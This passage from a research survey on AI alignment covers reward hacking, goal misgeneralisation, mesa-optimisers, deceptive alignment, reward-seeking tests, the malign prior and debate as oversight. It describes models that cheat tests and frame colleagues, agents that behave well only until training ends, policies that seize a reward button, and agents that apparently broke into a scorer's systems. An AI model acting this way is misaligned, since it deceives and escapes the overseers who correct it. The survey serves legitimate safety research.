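Aouad and colleagues propose letting the allowed KL divergence grow in proportion to ln(pM), because the preference data can't support more search than that. This rule doesn't require measuring value during training. Their largest dataset has 300,000 comparisons (M) over 1,000 prompts, so p would be about 1/1,000 if each answer suits only one prompt. The rule would then put the stopping point at roughly ln 300, or 5.7 nats, which is about the KL divergence produced by choosing the best of 800 answers. Nobody knows p for most real tasks, and the formula leaves out a constant factor.

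Using several scorers helps if they make different mistakes. In the bell-curve example, averaging four scorers with independent errors raises the value of the best of 1,000 candidates from 2.3 to 2.9. If the scorers share half of their error variance, adding more scorers cannot raise it above about 2.6. For heavy-tailed errors, taking the lowest score works better than averaging, because an answer's score is then inflated only if every scorer overrates it. With two independent scorers, the error that one candidate in a thousand exceeds falls from 31 to less than 6.

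Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which combining reward models, or marking down uncertain scores, reduced over-optimisation. But reward models trained on the same data are likely to share some errors, and Gao and colleagues note that reward models tend to be substantially correlated. For example, if all the models score longer answers higher, adding more models with the same bias won't correct it.

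Developers can also retrain the reward model on new human judgements during the search. Gao and colleagues work out what their formula for reinforcement learning implies. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same, the total gain is

d(α − β ln d + β ln k),

which is βd ln k more than a single round over the same distance. Retraining therefore reduces the loss from unfamiliar answers but not the loss from ordinary random errors, which the α term already includes. This is a calculation from the formula, and they didn't test it.

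However, revised tests can still have serious flaws. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and removing flawed ones. OpenAI's audit still found serious flaws in at least 82 of the 500 that remained. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, the AlphaEvolve team collected common forms of reward hacking and had a language model check new scorers for them before a search began. This caught many problems, but hacks still commonly appeared during the search. A user said it took "a lot of effort to close the loopholes".

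A revision can only fix problems developers notice. METR is reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was easy to see. It credits OpenAI in part for not training the model on its written reasoning, since such training could have taught the model to hide its intentions. If developers train a system until a monitor stops reporting problems, the monitor becomes another scorer, and the system may learn to avoid detection instead of behaving better. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer problems.

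### Whether evolution strategies hack less

A different search method might also help. Qiu and colleagues claim that evolution strategies (ES) are less prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights to give short answers. The scorer deducted a point for every character of difference in length between an answer and the shortest correct one. For "Name one primary color", the shortest correct answer was "Red". This scorer has an obvious flaw, because any three characters get full marks.

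Qiu and colleagues compared ES with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, using four 1,000-step runs for each setting. The table shows the mean and standard deviation across runs. The rewards must be on a different scale from the scorer's output, which is never positive.

| Method | Penalty for moving away | Reward | KL divergence | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | None | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | In some runs |
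| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | In some runs |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | None seen |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | None seen |
| ES, smaller changes | None | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | None seen |
| ES, larger changes | None | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | None seen |

With a weak penalty or none, GRPO sometimes learned to answer with short strings of meaningless symbols. The table excludes those runs. A stronger penalty stopped these answers. ES produced none even without a penalty, and its rewards varied much less between runs.

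Qiu and colleagues explain this by proposing that ES raises the average score of many slightly different models. A trick that works only for one exact setting of the weights fails for most of these models, so it brings little reward. Reinforcement learning instead tries random tokens and may find a single symbol that scores well. This explanation is plausible for fragile tricks, but averaging doesn't protect against a trick that still works after small changes to the weights.

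The evidence for the claim is thin. The experiment used one model, one simple task and two training questions. The table covers eight ES runs. If ES hacked the reward in a quarter of all runs, there would still be a 10 per cent chance of seeing no hacking in eight. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication. The AlphaEvolve results show that evolutionary search doesn't always prevent reward hacking, although AlphaEvolve searches over programs rather than small changes to weights.

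Other researchers have tested the related claim that ES changes a model less, and their results mostly disagree with Qiu and colleagues'. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) trained models on several tasks and measured the ratio of changes on other tasks to changes on the task being trained, which was 2.34 times as high for ES as for GRPO. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) finds that ES moved the weights several orders of magnitude further than GRPO, and that accuracy on an earlier task fell as the KL divergence grew. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) replies that large changes to a model's weights needn't change much of its behavior, and that they haven't been shown to cause the forgetting.

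A low KL divergence would not settle whether ES hacks less. Gao and colleagues warn against using it to compare different search methods, because a system can change a lot in ways that don't affect the score, while a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour substantially. A better test would use both methods to train systems on several scorers with known flaws, then count how often each system exploits those flaws at the same score.

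## What a high score leaves open about a system's aims

Suppose a developer had a scorer that marks only good answers as good and that no system can tamper with. A system with full marks has then behaved as intended on every input the scorer graded. But two systems can behave identically on those inputs while having different aims, and the difference may appear only later. In this debate, a system "wants" something or "aims at" it if the system reliably steers towards it, including in new situations. Neither term implies anything about feelings.

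### Three aims behind one record

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that learns to find its way through mazes. The scorer gives it a point for reaching a door, and every door in training happens to be red. The agent would get full marks whether it aimed to reach doors, to reach red things or to get the point itself.

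| Situation | Wants doors | Wants red things | Wants points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A red door, as in training | Goes to the door | Goes to the door | Goes to the door |
| A blue door and a red ball | Goes to the door | Goes to the ball | Goes wherever it expects a point |
| A red door, but no scoring | Goes to the door | Goes to the door | Has no reason to move |
| A red door and an editable score | Goes to the door | Goes to the door | Edits the score |

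More varied training can distinguish an aim of reaching doors from an aim of reaching red things. Suppose the doors in training share ten features that nothing else in the mazes has, such as being a door, being red and standing in a corner. An aim could require any combination of these features, so 1,023 aims fit the training record equally well. One scored level with a blue door rules out every aim that requires redness and leaves 511. A few well-chosen levels can rule out many aims, but only those that require features the developers think of varying.

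Searching for a high score cannot favor an agent that wants to reach doors over one that wants points. If the scorer is always right, it gives a point exactly when the agent reaches a door, so both aims lead to the same actions. On a level where the scorer made a mistake, the two agents would act differently, but the one that wants points would score higher, and the search would keep it.

Sometimes the training data show which aim is being rewarded, but the search still can't select for it. In another example from Hubinger and colleagues, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the scorer rewards lamplight. The data reveal this because the reward comes with the light rather than with the press. But an agent that wants to press the button presses it just as often as one that wants light, so a search that scores agents by their behaviour doesn't favour either.

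### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) deliberately produced such a failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. The game generated many different levels, so the agent had to learn general skills.

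When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. If the agent's abilities had failed in the new situation, it would have got stuck or died.

The number of coins the agent collects understates the failure, because the agent often runs into the coin on its way. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later version of the experiment, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava, which might account for the difference.

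A little more variety in training fixed the problem. Langosco and colleagues found a great improvement when they placed coins randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Mazes needed more variety, as an agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner kept relying on the location until the cheese was spread over quite a large area in training.

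It was less obvious how to fix the problem in two other experiments. In one, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, but nothing in its training determined which choice was right. In the other, an agent was rewarded for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, and the agent learned to treat collecting them as a goal in itself. When keys were plentiful, it routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless.

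These were small networks playing simple games that the researchers designed to bring out the failure. The results prove that a correct reward is not enough to produce the right aim, but they can't show how often large models go wrong in this way.

### Why training might produce a planner

A system with the wrong aim is more dangerous if it can make plans. Hubinger and colleagues argue that training could produce a system that plans toward a different aim from the one its scorer rewards, and that such a system might behave well in training only because it expects to be tested.

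"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through options, such as plans, for those that do best by an objective represented inside it. A chess program that looks ahead is an optimiser, but a bottle cap isn't, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything. The paper focuses on networks that become optimisers during training although nobody designed them to, which it calls *mesa-optimisers*.

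A simple model illustrates why this might happen. Training has P bits of effort to spend, where one bit is enough to halve the options. It can spend them on tuning the system's habits, but if the system will face N kinds of situation that each need a different response, the tuning has to be divided among them. Training can also build a planner that supplies x bits in every situation, at a one-off cost of f(x). The total for each situation is

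(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) is x². With two kinds of situation, the best planner supplies one bit, and nearly all the effort goes into tuning. With 100 kinds, the best planner supplies 50 bits, for a total of 125, compared with 100 from tuning alone. With 1,000 kinds, all the effort should go into the planner, which gives 100 bits, compared with 10 from tuning alone. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model rests on questionable assumptions. They also argue that training favours compact systems, and that a general method for finding good actions can be much more compact than a list of them.

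*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a forum post from 2022, objects that compactness matters when humans write programs or when a search looks for short ones, but hardly matters in gradient descent. The network being trained does a fixed amount of calculation, for instance 50 steps in sequence, and comparing many plans would use up calculation that could have gone into better rules of thumb. The post therefore predicts that gradient descent will produce something more like a large collection of such rules. It makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as random mazes, and its argument doesn't cover systems that steer towards a goal without comparing options, such as thermostats.

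Commenters replied that good planners don't list every option. People solve hard problems by splitting them up and drawing analogies, and may consider only a few dozen solutions. That would not count as search in the post's sense, so the dispute is partly about words. The premise of a fixed budget has also weakened since 2022, because models such as DeepSeek's R1 can reason at length before they answer. Hubinger and colleagues had suggested that the ability to store and reuse intermediate results would make inner search more likely.

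Goal misgeneralisation doesn't require planning, because an agent can run past a coin out of habit. Planning would affect how competently a system pursued a wrong aim in situations its training never covered.

### Why its aim might be the wrong one

An aim that usually accompanies the intended goal may be easier to act on than the goal itself. Hubinger and colleagues point out that if people cared only about spreading their genes, a child would have to work out that stubbing its toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain can avoid the injury without that calculation. A search that improves a system in small steps may also find simple aims first, because learning what the intended goal depends on helps only once the system can influence those things.

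They illustrate the possibilities with cleaning robots. A robot that wants to sweep dusty floors may scatter the dust so that it can sweep again. One that wants dust in its vacuum cleaner may vacuum the soil out of a plant pot. A third robot wants as little stuff as possible to exist and mistakenly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. It cleans well until it learns that cleaning doesn't destroy dirt, so more knowledge makes its behaviour worse.

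Hubinger and colleagues add that far more aims fit a training record by accident than match the intended goal. But the number of wrong aims doesn't determine how likely training is to produce one, because training favours simple functions over complicated ones. Training is likely to produce a wrong aim only if that aim is easy to learn and fits the whole record. In CoinRun, moving right was easier to learn than finding the coin, but adding a small share of different levels to the training changed the result.

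The intended goal may also be easier to learn for a language model than for a game-playing agent that starts from nothing. Pretraining gives the model concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before reinforcement learning begins, so training may only need to connect its behaviour to them. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who writes as TurnTrout, says that alignment now seems much easier to him than it did in mid-2022. He is particularly encouraged by how far instruction-following training generalises. But pretraining also gives the model the concept of a grader, which makes the goal of getting a high score easier to learn too.

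### Behaving well because of a test

A planner that understands its situation could get a perfect score while having a different aim from the one the scorer rewards. Hubinger and colleagues call this *deceptive alignment* and illustrate it with an agent that plays five rounds on a small grid. The scorer rewards the agent for going to corner A, but its own aim is to visit corner B as often as possible. The search can change the agent only in the first two rounds. If the agent goes to B in the first round, the search corrects its aim, and it never visits B again. If it goes to A in both of the first two rounds, it keeps its aim and can go to B in the remaining three. An agent that understands all this will go to A until training ends.

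The agent has to care about what happens after the search changes it. Hubinger and colleagues don't know when training would encourage this, but they think it is most likely when tasks require planning across sessions. A model trained on short, separate tasks gains nothing from such an aim, although it might acquire one anyway.

The system also has to know that it is being selected for its behaviour, and roughly what behaviour is rewarded. This was speculative in 2019, but language models' training data now includes text about AI training. The system must also expect the threat of modification to end. It is unlikely to learn that by trial and error, so it would have to work it out by reasoning. Hiding the end of training may not help. An agent on the grid that can't tell which round it is in would do best by choosing at random, with a somewhat better than even chance of going to B.

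A deceptive system also uses computation to look for opportunities to defect, while an honest system could spend that computation on the task. Hubinger and colleagues suspect that this disadvantage is small on difficult tasks. They call their work speculative and wrote that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers.

### The evolution analogy

People are the standard example of a search producing a planner whose aims differ from what the search selected for. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but the brains it produced plan for food, company, comfort and much else, and many people choose to have no children. Hubinger and colleagues use the case as an illustration and partly as proof that this can happen, but they warn that the analogy fails when examined closely.

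One weakness of the analogy with evolution is that early humans couldn't have aimed at spreading their genes, because they knew nothing about genes and had no means of finding out. To have this aim, they would have needed an inborn model of DNA and of everything that affects reproduction. A language model can read about its graders and about what its developers intend, so it could at least aim to satisfy either.

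Evolution also had to encode the brain in a genome that is tiny by comparison. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that this bottleneck favours compact planners, whereas gradient descent sets every weight directly. A commenter replied that, even without the bottleneck, people would hardly have been so successful if they couldn't search for solutions. The failure is also only partial when measured by reproduction, since there are now more than eight billion people.

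Turner uses the evolution analogy against a different claim, that a system selected for high reward will want reward. Evolution selected for genetic fitness but didn't produce creatures that want it, so the inference doesn't hold in general. This leaves open what the system will want. He thinks learning within a person's brain is a more informative comparison. People come to care about their friends or their dogs partly through the brain's reward system, and most of them don't come to value the reward signal above everything else.

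The example shows that a search can produce capable planners that don't share its objective. It is a single case, with an unusual search and an objective the planners couldn't understand, so it gives little evidence about how often this happens.

### Reward as a cause and reward as an aim

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that reward can shape a system's aims without becoming one of them. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the calculations that led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot may later find out that it could press the button itself, but nothing in its past has strengthened a desire for presses. It may even avoid the button, because pressing it would reinforce button-pressing and leave more rubbish on the floor.

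One might object that the robot could have been thinking about reward all along. Turner replied in 2022 that it might just as well have been thinking about the blue wall behind the bin, but he has since withdrawn this reply for language models. These models know what a reward is before reinforcement learning starts, so thoughts about reward can occur early and training can strengthen them.

Training on varied tasks may also strengthen such thoughts by favouring ways of thinking that are useful everywhere, according to a comment on *Physics of RL*, an analysis of a toy model. Asking what the grader rewards helps in every task, while skill at recognising rubbish helps in only one, so the first would be reinforced more often if what the system learns in one task carries over to the next. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that wanting reward is a simple aim that leads to high reward without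 extra steps of reasoning, and that several related aims share this advantage. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question, notes that the writer gwern disputes Turner's claim for a broad range of learning methods. Even a simple method may train a network that runs its own planning algorithm, which might plan for reward.

Turner still holds that wanting reward doesn't follow from the definition of reinforcement learning. He distinguishes wanting reward from *specification gaming*, in which a system finds an unintended way to satisfy a task's requirements, such as writing the expected test answers into a program. He considers almost all the reward hacking seen so far to be specification gaming. As evidence, he cites an Anthropic experiment that tried to lead Claude step by step towards rewriting its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. He also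 predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not on its own produce a system that tries to influence its reward signal and chooses reward over completing the task more than 70 per cent of the time, across varied tasks.

The difference between wanting reward and wanting what earns it matters more as a system becomes more capable. *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (Turner and Garrett Baker, 2022) compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard and behave well. One child wants the same thing, while the other wants his mother to judge that he is working hard and behaving well. They act alike at first. Then the second child notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and rates plans more highly if they involve spending time near the teacher. Once the child is clever enough, he finds an argument or a strange pattern of scribbles that makes her give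 him an absurdly high rating.

A system that has completely adopted its scorer's standard as its own aim is like the second child. It only looks for inputs that the scorer would overrate, so it doesn't have to tamper with anything. Even a scorer that was right on every input in training will probably be wrong about some others. Turner and Baker conclude that developers should not try to build such systems. Their alternative depends on knowing how to build a system like the first child, and they accept that a very capable system with slightly wrong values could still go wrong in other ways.

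### From cheating on tests to other misbehaviour

A system that learns to cheat in training might learn only some useful tricks, or it might change more generally. Anthropic tested this in a 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by training language models on programming tasks whose tests they could cheat. The models learned about the cheats either from their prompts or from synthetic documents in earlier training. The models that started cheating then misbehaved in unrelated tests too, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*.

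Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the study at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models from the Olmo and GPT-OSS families. For the document version, they trained the models on about 70,000 synthetic articles, papers and blog posts that described three ways to cheat. Both Olmo models then learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did. For the prompt version, they described the cheats in the prompt and asked the models not to use them. All four models still learned to cheat in most of the settings tried.

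The table shows the average rate of misbehaviour across six tests and the rate on one test of whether the model would frame a colleague. The prompt results come from some of the worst runs.

| Model (billions of weights) | Source of the cheats | Six tests | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo (7) | Prompt | 4.0% | 18% |
| GPT-OSS (20) | Prompt | 4.1% | 4% |
| Olmo (32) | Prompt | 6.4% | 27% |
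| Olmo (7), run 1 | Documents | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo (7), run 2 | Documents | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo (32), run 1 | Documents | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo (32), run 2 | Documents | 5.7% | 15% |

The averages depend heavily on one test, without which the misbehaviour rate in the worst run falls from 12.8 to 2.4 per cent. To check whether cheating was the cause, Golechha and colleagues trained comparison models in the same way but with the cheats disabled. The larger Olmo model misbehaved significantly more than its comparison model. The evidence for the smaller one was less clear, partly because its comparison model had also come to misbehave somewhat more. In two of the four models, training on the documents increased misbehaviour before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had not found. When Golechha and colleagues accidentally combined documents and prompts, the largest GPT-OSS model cheated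 but misbehaved less than its comparison models.

They conclude that training reliably produced cheating but did not reliably produce broader misalignment. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* says recent evidence suggests that reward hacking generalises widely, which is too strong given these results. Cheating can spread to unrelated behaviour, but whether it does seems to depend on details of the model and its training that nobody has identified.

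### Measuring whether a model follows the grader

A model can cheat out of habit, so cheating doesn't reveal its aims. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, introduces a more direct test, which gives two copies of a model opposite beliefs about its grader and compares their behaviour. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's beliefs about the grader's preferences cause its behaviour.

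One experiment uses two ways of writing the same Python code, comprehensions and loops. The researchers train one copy of a model on synthetic documents in which the grader rewards comprehensions and the user prefers loops, and another copy on documents that reverse these preferences. If the first copy writes comprehensions 90 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent, the *grader gap* is the difference, 70 points. The documents give the user and the grader opposite preferences because a model that aims only to please the user might otherwise treat the grader's preference as a guide to the user's.

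Højmark and colleagues applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow over the run. The gap stayed small when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as the user and the company's leadership. The late version also broke promises and falsified records much more readily if it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost. In a separate example, a model answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones.

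They checked the method on two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. The gap was 86 points for the one based on the larger GPT-OSS model, compared with 33 for the original. The other, based on Kimi K2.5, changed far less, which fits Redwood's view that it had learned cheating less thoroughly. They also trained three models, one to flatter the user, one to flatter the grader and one to flatter the leadership. On short programming tasks, each model followed the authority it had learned to flatter.

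This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a model aim for a high score, and it counts against the broad form of Turner's view. It doesn't refute his prediction, because the models followed the grader's supposed preferences without trying to influence the reward signal. The test also doesn't show why a model follows the grader. It might seek approval for its own sake, or to avoid being modified, as in deceptive alignment. The case of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to learn how their scorer worked, doesn't answer that question either.

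If a model seeks reward, a good result on a safety test is weak evidence about how it behaves when nobody is grading it. Training against its misbehaviour may only teach it what graders reward. Højmark and colleagues recommend testing models throughout training as well as at the end.

### Short programs or gradient descent

Searching exhaustively through programs and keeping the shortest one with a perfect score would probably be worse in this respect than gradient descent. Suppose the task is a single maze with a thousand left-or-right turns. A program that stores the route needs about 1,000 bits, while a general maze solver might need 500. The search would return the solver, which can plan a route through any maze, although the scorer tested only one. Hubinger and colleagues think the shortest program for a task is more likely to be an optimiser than a program found by gradient descent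 is.

A preference for short programs may also favour deceptive ones. A program with the intended goal built in must contain a description of that goal. A program with a simpler aim can leave most of this description out, because it can work out from its inputs what the scorer rewards and comply while that serves its aim. But an honest program could leave out the same description by aiming at whatever its developers intend, so shortness alone doesn't determine which kind the search finds.

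Penalising slow programs makes inner search less likely to be selected, but it favours aims that are quick to calculate, and those may be the wrong ones. Levin's universal search penalises slowness only mildly. Taking a million times as many steps counts against a program no more than being 20 bits longer, so a planner that is 30 bits shorter than a set of habits is preferred even if it is a million times slower. Hubinger and colleagues conjectured that the smallest circuit for a task is never an optimiser. A commenter on *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* cites a later argument that if search is the most efficient solution to some task, someone could construct a task whose smallest circuit is deceptive.

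Gradient descent and evolution strategies both move by small steps, so they can miss a program that works only when it is complete. An exhaustive search considers every program, good or bad. An advantage is that no candidate can influence what the search tries next, whereas a planner that emerges during gradient training might learn to protect its aim from later updates. But an exhaustive search selects a candidate only once, and after that the candidate no longer risks rejection. Gradient training also gives developers intermediate versions to examine. Nobody can run an exhaustive search on interesting tasks, so this comparison is theoretical.

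### The malign prior

The *Solomonoff prior* is the set of weights that AIXI and Solomonoff's rule for prediction give to programs. A program's weight halves with each extra bit of length. In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that predictions based on this prior might serve somebody else's aims. The prior is called *malign* if they do.

Suppose the Solomonoff prior is used to predict what a camera will record. One program could simulate our universe from its physical laws and read off the light that reaches the camera. Besides the laws, it has to specify where and when the camera exists, which might take 200 bits. Another program simulates a different universe with equally short laws, where intelligent beings evolve. They realise that someone may be relying on the prior, and they write predictions of the camera's recordings where a short program can find them. The predictions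 are correct for years. Then, when an important decision depends on the camera, the beings write a false prediction that serves their own aims.

This program is very roundabout, but it might be shorter than the accurate one. It doesn't need the camera's location, because the beings decide what to predict. If they predict a billion important recordings, picking out this one takes about 30 bits, and finding the place where they write might take another 20. If the program takes 50 bits and the accurate one takes 200, it has 2^150 times the weight, and both fit all the data until the false prediction.

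The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The beings would need to predict our world accurately and think the effort worthwhile. Different groups might want different false predictions, which could weaken each group's influence. The weights also depend on the programming language, and a language that made our universe easy to describe would give the honest program more weight.

The prior can also be badly wrong only a limited number of times. If the honest program is 500 bits long and predicts every recording with certainty, the combined prediction loses at most 500 bits of log loss in total. Each time it gives the actual outcome a probability of 1 per cent or less, it loses at least 6.6 bits, so this can happen at most 75 times. That limit would be reassuring for a weather forecast, but it helps less if someone stakes everything on one prediction.

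A more practical objection is that computing is limited. Simulating a universe until intelligent beings appear takes an enormous number of steps, and at Levin's rate, 10^100 steps count the same as 332 extra bits of program length. A program that simply simulated our universe would be just as slow, but a faster, approximate predictor could beat both. A language model that does a few hundred billion operations per token can't simulate the history of a universe at all, so the argument gives little reason to distrust models trained by gradient descent.

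## What would remain unsolved if search were free

*Aligning a toy model of optimization*, a 2019 forum post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, asks whether anyone could build an aligned AI if search were free. He imagines a magic box called Opt. Given a program U that assigns a score to any string of n bits, Opt returns the string with the highest score, using only n times as much computation as running U once. For a network whose 31 million weights take up 496 million bits, finding the best setting would take as much computation as 496 million evaluations, instead of the 2^496,000,000 that exhaustive search needs.

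Christiano accepts that no real program could do what Opt does for every U. He studies Opt because it is simpler than machine learning. If someone proved that nobody could align Opt, he would see that as slightly bad news for aligning real systems.

### Two calls and a reward channel

Christiano first describes an AI that uses Opt without any attempt at alignment:

1. Collect data from many sensors. One of them is a reward channel, which records the rewards that people give the system.
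2. Call Opt to find a program M that predicts the data well.
3. Call Opt again to find a policy that earns a high reward when it interacts with M.

Suppose the reward channel is a button worth one point per press, and satisfied staff press it once an hour. In a year, a policy that works honestly earns 8,760 points, while one that gains control of the button and presses it once a second earns about 31.5 million. Even if the attempt succeeds only once in a thousand times and otherwise earns nothing, it averages about 31,500 points, so the second call to Opt ranks it above honest work. An accurate M makes this more likely, because it predicts that the button works no matter who presses it.

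Protecting the reward channel may not help. If the channel is hard to influence and the policy plans far ahead, Christiano expects that the policy may competently acquire influence to get a high reward. A policy that can't control the channel directly has more use for money, access and allies.

He wants an aligned AI that would be as good as the unaligned one at acquiring influence but would use it to keep people safe, give them time to think, and stay responsive to their instructions. It should also need only slightly more resources than the unaligned design. Ideally this overhead would shrink towards zero as a share of the total as models grow, and at worst it would be a constant factor.

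A commenter suggested dropping the efficiency requirement at first and looking for any aligned AI, however slow. Christiano asked what would then count as a solution, and whether a fast imitation of a human would qualify. The commenter guessed that it would not, because the imitation might have selfish goals. Even without the efficiency requirement, they had not agreed on a problem statement to give to Opt.

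### Rewarding answers that nobody can check

Christiano hopes to use Opt to find a second policy that answers questions using all of the first one's knowledge. If the first policy's plan leads to control of the button, the second policy's answers would reveal this when someone asked. People could also ask it for the best thing to do, and its answers would draw on the first policy's knowledge of how to gain influence. This requires an objective that rewards good answers. It also requires an argument that a suitable answering policy exists and is only slightly more complicated than the first policy.

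The objective would still be hard to specify because people don't know all the answers. Suppose experts label 10,000 answers about what is happening in a guarded building, and get 200 wrong because someone has tampered with a camera. An honest policy that gives the correct answers agrees with 9,800 labels, while a policy that predicts what the experts will believe agrees with all 10,000. Opt therefore returns the second policy, although a weaker search might have stopped at the honest one.

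Removing the 200 bad labels would require knowing which ones they are. Even then, the two policies would only tie with full marks, and they would still give different answers to questions too hard for the experts. Finding a training method that selects the honest policy is the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, which Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set out in 2021.

It is also unclear what it means for a policy to "know" something. Christiano means roughly what an ideal reasoner would conclude from learning that the policy earns a high reward. If the reasoner knows that a delivery policy is the best possible and always turns left at a junction, it can infer that the left-hand road is probably open. This inference is more straightforward for a policy from Opt than for one from ordinary training, which may turn left only because doing so earned reward in training.

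### Debate

*Debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is one way to reward answers that people can't check alone. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge decides which is right. Suppose they disagree about the sum of 1,024 numbers, and the judge has time to look up only one. The first debater gives a total and a subtotal for each half. If the total is wrong but the subtotals add up to it, at least one subtotal is wrong. The opponent picks a half with a wrong subtotal, and the first debater has to split it again. After ten rounds one number remains, and the judge looks it up.

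Debate works because the opponent can find the mistake, but in an *obfuscated argument*, a dishonest debater makes a case so complicated that neither side can locate the flaw. The judge may also err. Formal analyses prove that an efficient algorithm can catch a wrong claim with only a few human judgements, but *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers people who do the checking themselves and sometimes do it badly. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person does the check incorrectly. If a false claim has a 30 per cent chance of surviving each round, it has a 0.24 per cent chance of surviving five independent rounds, but more rounds don't help if the same bias fools the judge every time.

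Most of the early evidence for debate came from tests where the debaters could read a passage hidden from the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports smaller gains when the judge was simply a weaker model. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI argues for an answer and the judge asks it questions. Consultancy can look worse than it is if the experimenters make the consultant defend an answer it wouldn't have chosen.

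*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate with 507 human judges who were not experts in the topics. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers aimed for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

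| Judge | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Consultancy | 51.25% | 48.75% |
| One person | Debate | 41.30% | 57.61% |
| Group of people | Debate and a weighted vote | 45.83% | 65.28% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.85% | 90.40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.26% | 78.95% |

Debate corrected many mistaken beliefs, but single judges scored 57.61 per cent where guessing would have scored 50. If the sample was 92 people, as the figures suggest, that difference is not statistically significant. Judges also did somewhat better on a related question that the debate hadn't covered, but that gain was not significant either. When similar judges discussed a case, minorities with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than minorities with the wrong answer did. In groups of diverse judges, minorities with the wrong answer switched more often.

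Debate can also serve as a training signal. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. A weaker, fixed Gemini model judged whether each solution was correct. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

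Without a critic, the solver soon learned to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent without the critic, 74.7 per cent with it, and 77.3 per cent when training used the true answers, so debate closed 45 per cent of the gap between the first figure and the last. Developers without true answers can't tell when to stop training, so keeping accuracy at its peak matters more than raising the peak.

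The critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew longer and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long text. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this, but also prevented fuller explanations that might have helped. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, debaters would probably end up exploiting the judge. They cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose but the critic still learned to win with spurious objections.

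Debaters may also do better by cooperating. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests a method in which two AI consultants work through their disagreement in front of a judge instead of trying to win. The method beat debate in 10 of 12 conditions, most clearly with weak judges, though debate was effective with stronger judges. In one test, the judge did best by reading two independent answers.

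### Amplification needs more than one objective

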